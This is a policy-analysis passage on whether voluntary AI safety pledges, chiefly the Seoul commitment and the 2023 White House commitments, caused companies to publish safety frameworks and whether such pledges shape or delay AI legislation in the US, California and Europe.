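It also helps if the pledge names specific outputs. A company that promises "public goods" can wait a few years and present its most successful tools as the result, which is harder to do if it promised two particular tests. It helps even more if the company says, when it makes the pledge, which of the promised outputs it had already planned or paid for. Readers could then tell existing projects from new ones, provided the company is truthful about its plans.

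Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what the companies did. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken to meet them. Anthropic could also list the date it decided on each action. If most of the dates came before the pledge, the page would be a record of good practice, but not of the pledge's effect.

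### Did the Seoul pledge produce the safety frameworks?

Safety frameworks are the easiest of the promised outputs to test in this way, because the Seoul pledge specified the document and set a deadline. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one within weeks of that deadline, but three of those frameworks predate the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit, possibly with the summit in mind. The pledge could have caused the other nine.

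The timing supports the pledge. If companies had published simply because models were becoming more dangerous, we would expect new frameworks to keep appearing through 2025. METR's count instead stayed at 12 until the end of the year. European law is another possible cause, since its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but no further signatory had published a framework by December. (Some may have given one privately to European officials.)

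Comparing signatories with other companies is less helpful. The table covers the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026.

| | Had published a safety framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in Seoul | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Mistral, Z.ai |
| Did not sign | None | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |

Five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories had. This is weak evidence that the pledge led companies to publish, because two non-signatories are far too few for a firm conclusion and both are Chinese. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which is also Chinese, signed but didn't publish a framework. Nationality therefore predicts the results slightly better than signing does. The only exception is Mistral, a French company that signed but didn't publish one.

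The Seoul pledge probably led several companies to publish a framework earlier than they would have otherwise, in large part because it set a deadline. Of the joint pledges, it has the strongest case for having caused its output. It is still unclear whether those companies became more careful or only wrote down what they were already doing.

The pledge has probably mattered less since then. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. California's law now requires the companies it covers to publish a framework, whatever they promised in Seoul. We should therefore hesitate to credit the pledge with improvements in 2026, unless a company clearly goes beyond what the law requires.

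### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Developers argue that pledges let an industry try out a practice before lawmakers write it into law. Their best evidence is safety frameworks, which companies wrote voluntarily for two years before California made them compulsory. Lawmakers could see which parts worked and which were too vague. Wang and colleagues, who often criticize the companies, accept that voluntary measures can let companies test different approaches and make practices more similar across countries.

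Pledges can also outlast government policy. President Biden's executive order on AI imposed mandatory requirements on developers, but the next administration rescinded it. Nobody revoked the voluntary commitments of 2023. This advantage is limited because the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so a company could stop following one without telling anybody.

The pledges' effect on the AI Act is also easy to exaggerate. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. Developers' practices influenced its rules for the most capable models, but Europe would have had an AI law without the pledges.

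Critics reply that pledges relieve the pressure to legislate, because a government can announce that it has acted and companies get credit before they have done anything. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it hasn't changed at all. In September 2026, leading American developers signed another voluntary accord at the White House. Congress still hadn't made the main promises from the first White House commitments, in 2023, binding on them.

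Companies have also opposed laws that resembled their promises. In 2024, a few months after promising in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required large developers to write and follow safety protocols. The bill also contained other duties that a company could reasonably object to. The governor vetoed it, but California passed a narrower one a year later.

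A delay matters more if the pledges weaken in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

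None of this shows that the pledges caused the delay. Congress might not have passed a law even if the companies had promised nothing, since it often fails to legislate on subjects where companies have made no promises. Europe and California both passed laws covering companies that had already made pledges, so pledges evidently don't prevent legislation. There is stronger evidence that pledges shape the content of laws than that they delay them, but the same pledge could do both.

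Companies' lobbying is a better test of their commitment to a pledge than their general statements in favour of regulation. When a legislature considers a bill that would make a company's pledge binding, the company can support it, oppose it or ask for changes. If the company objects to what it pledged to do, it presumably valued being able to stop keeping the pledge. We learn little from its requests to change duties that it never promised to accept.
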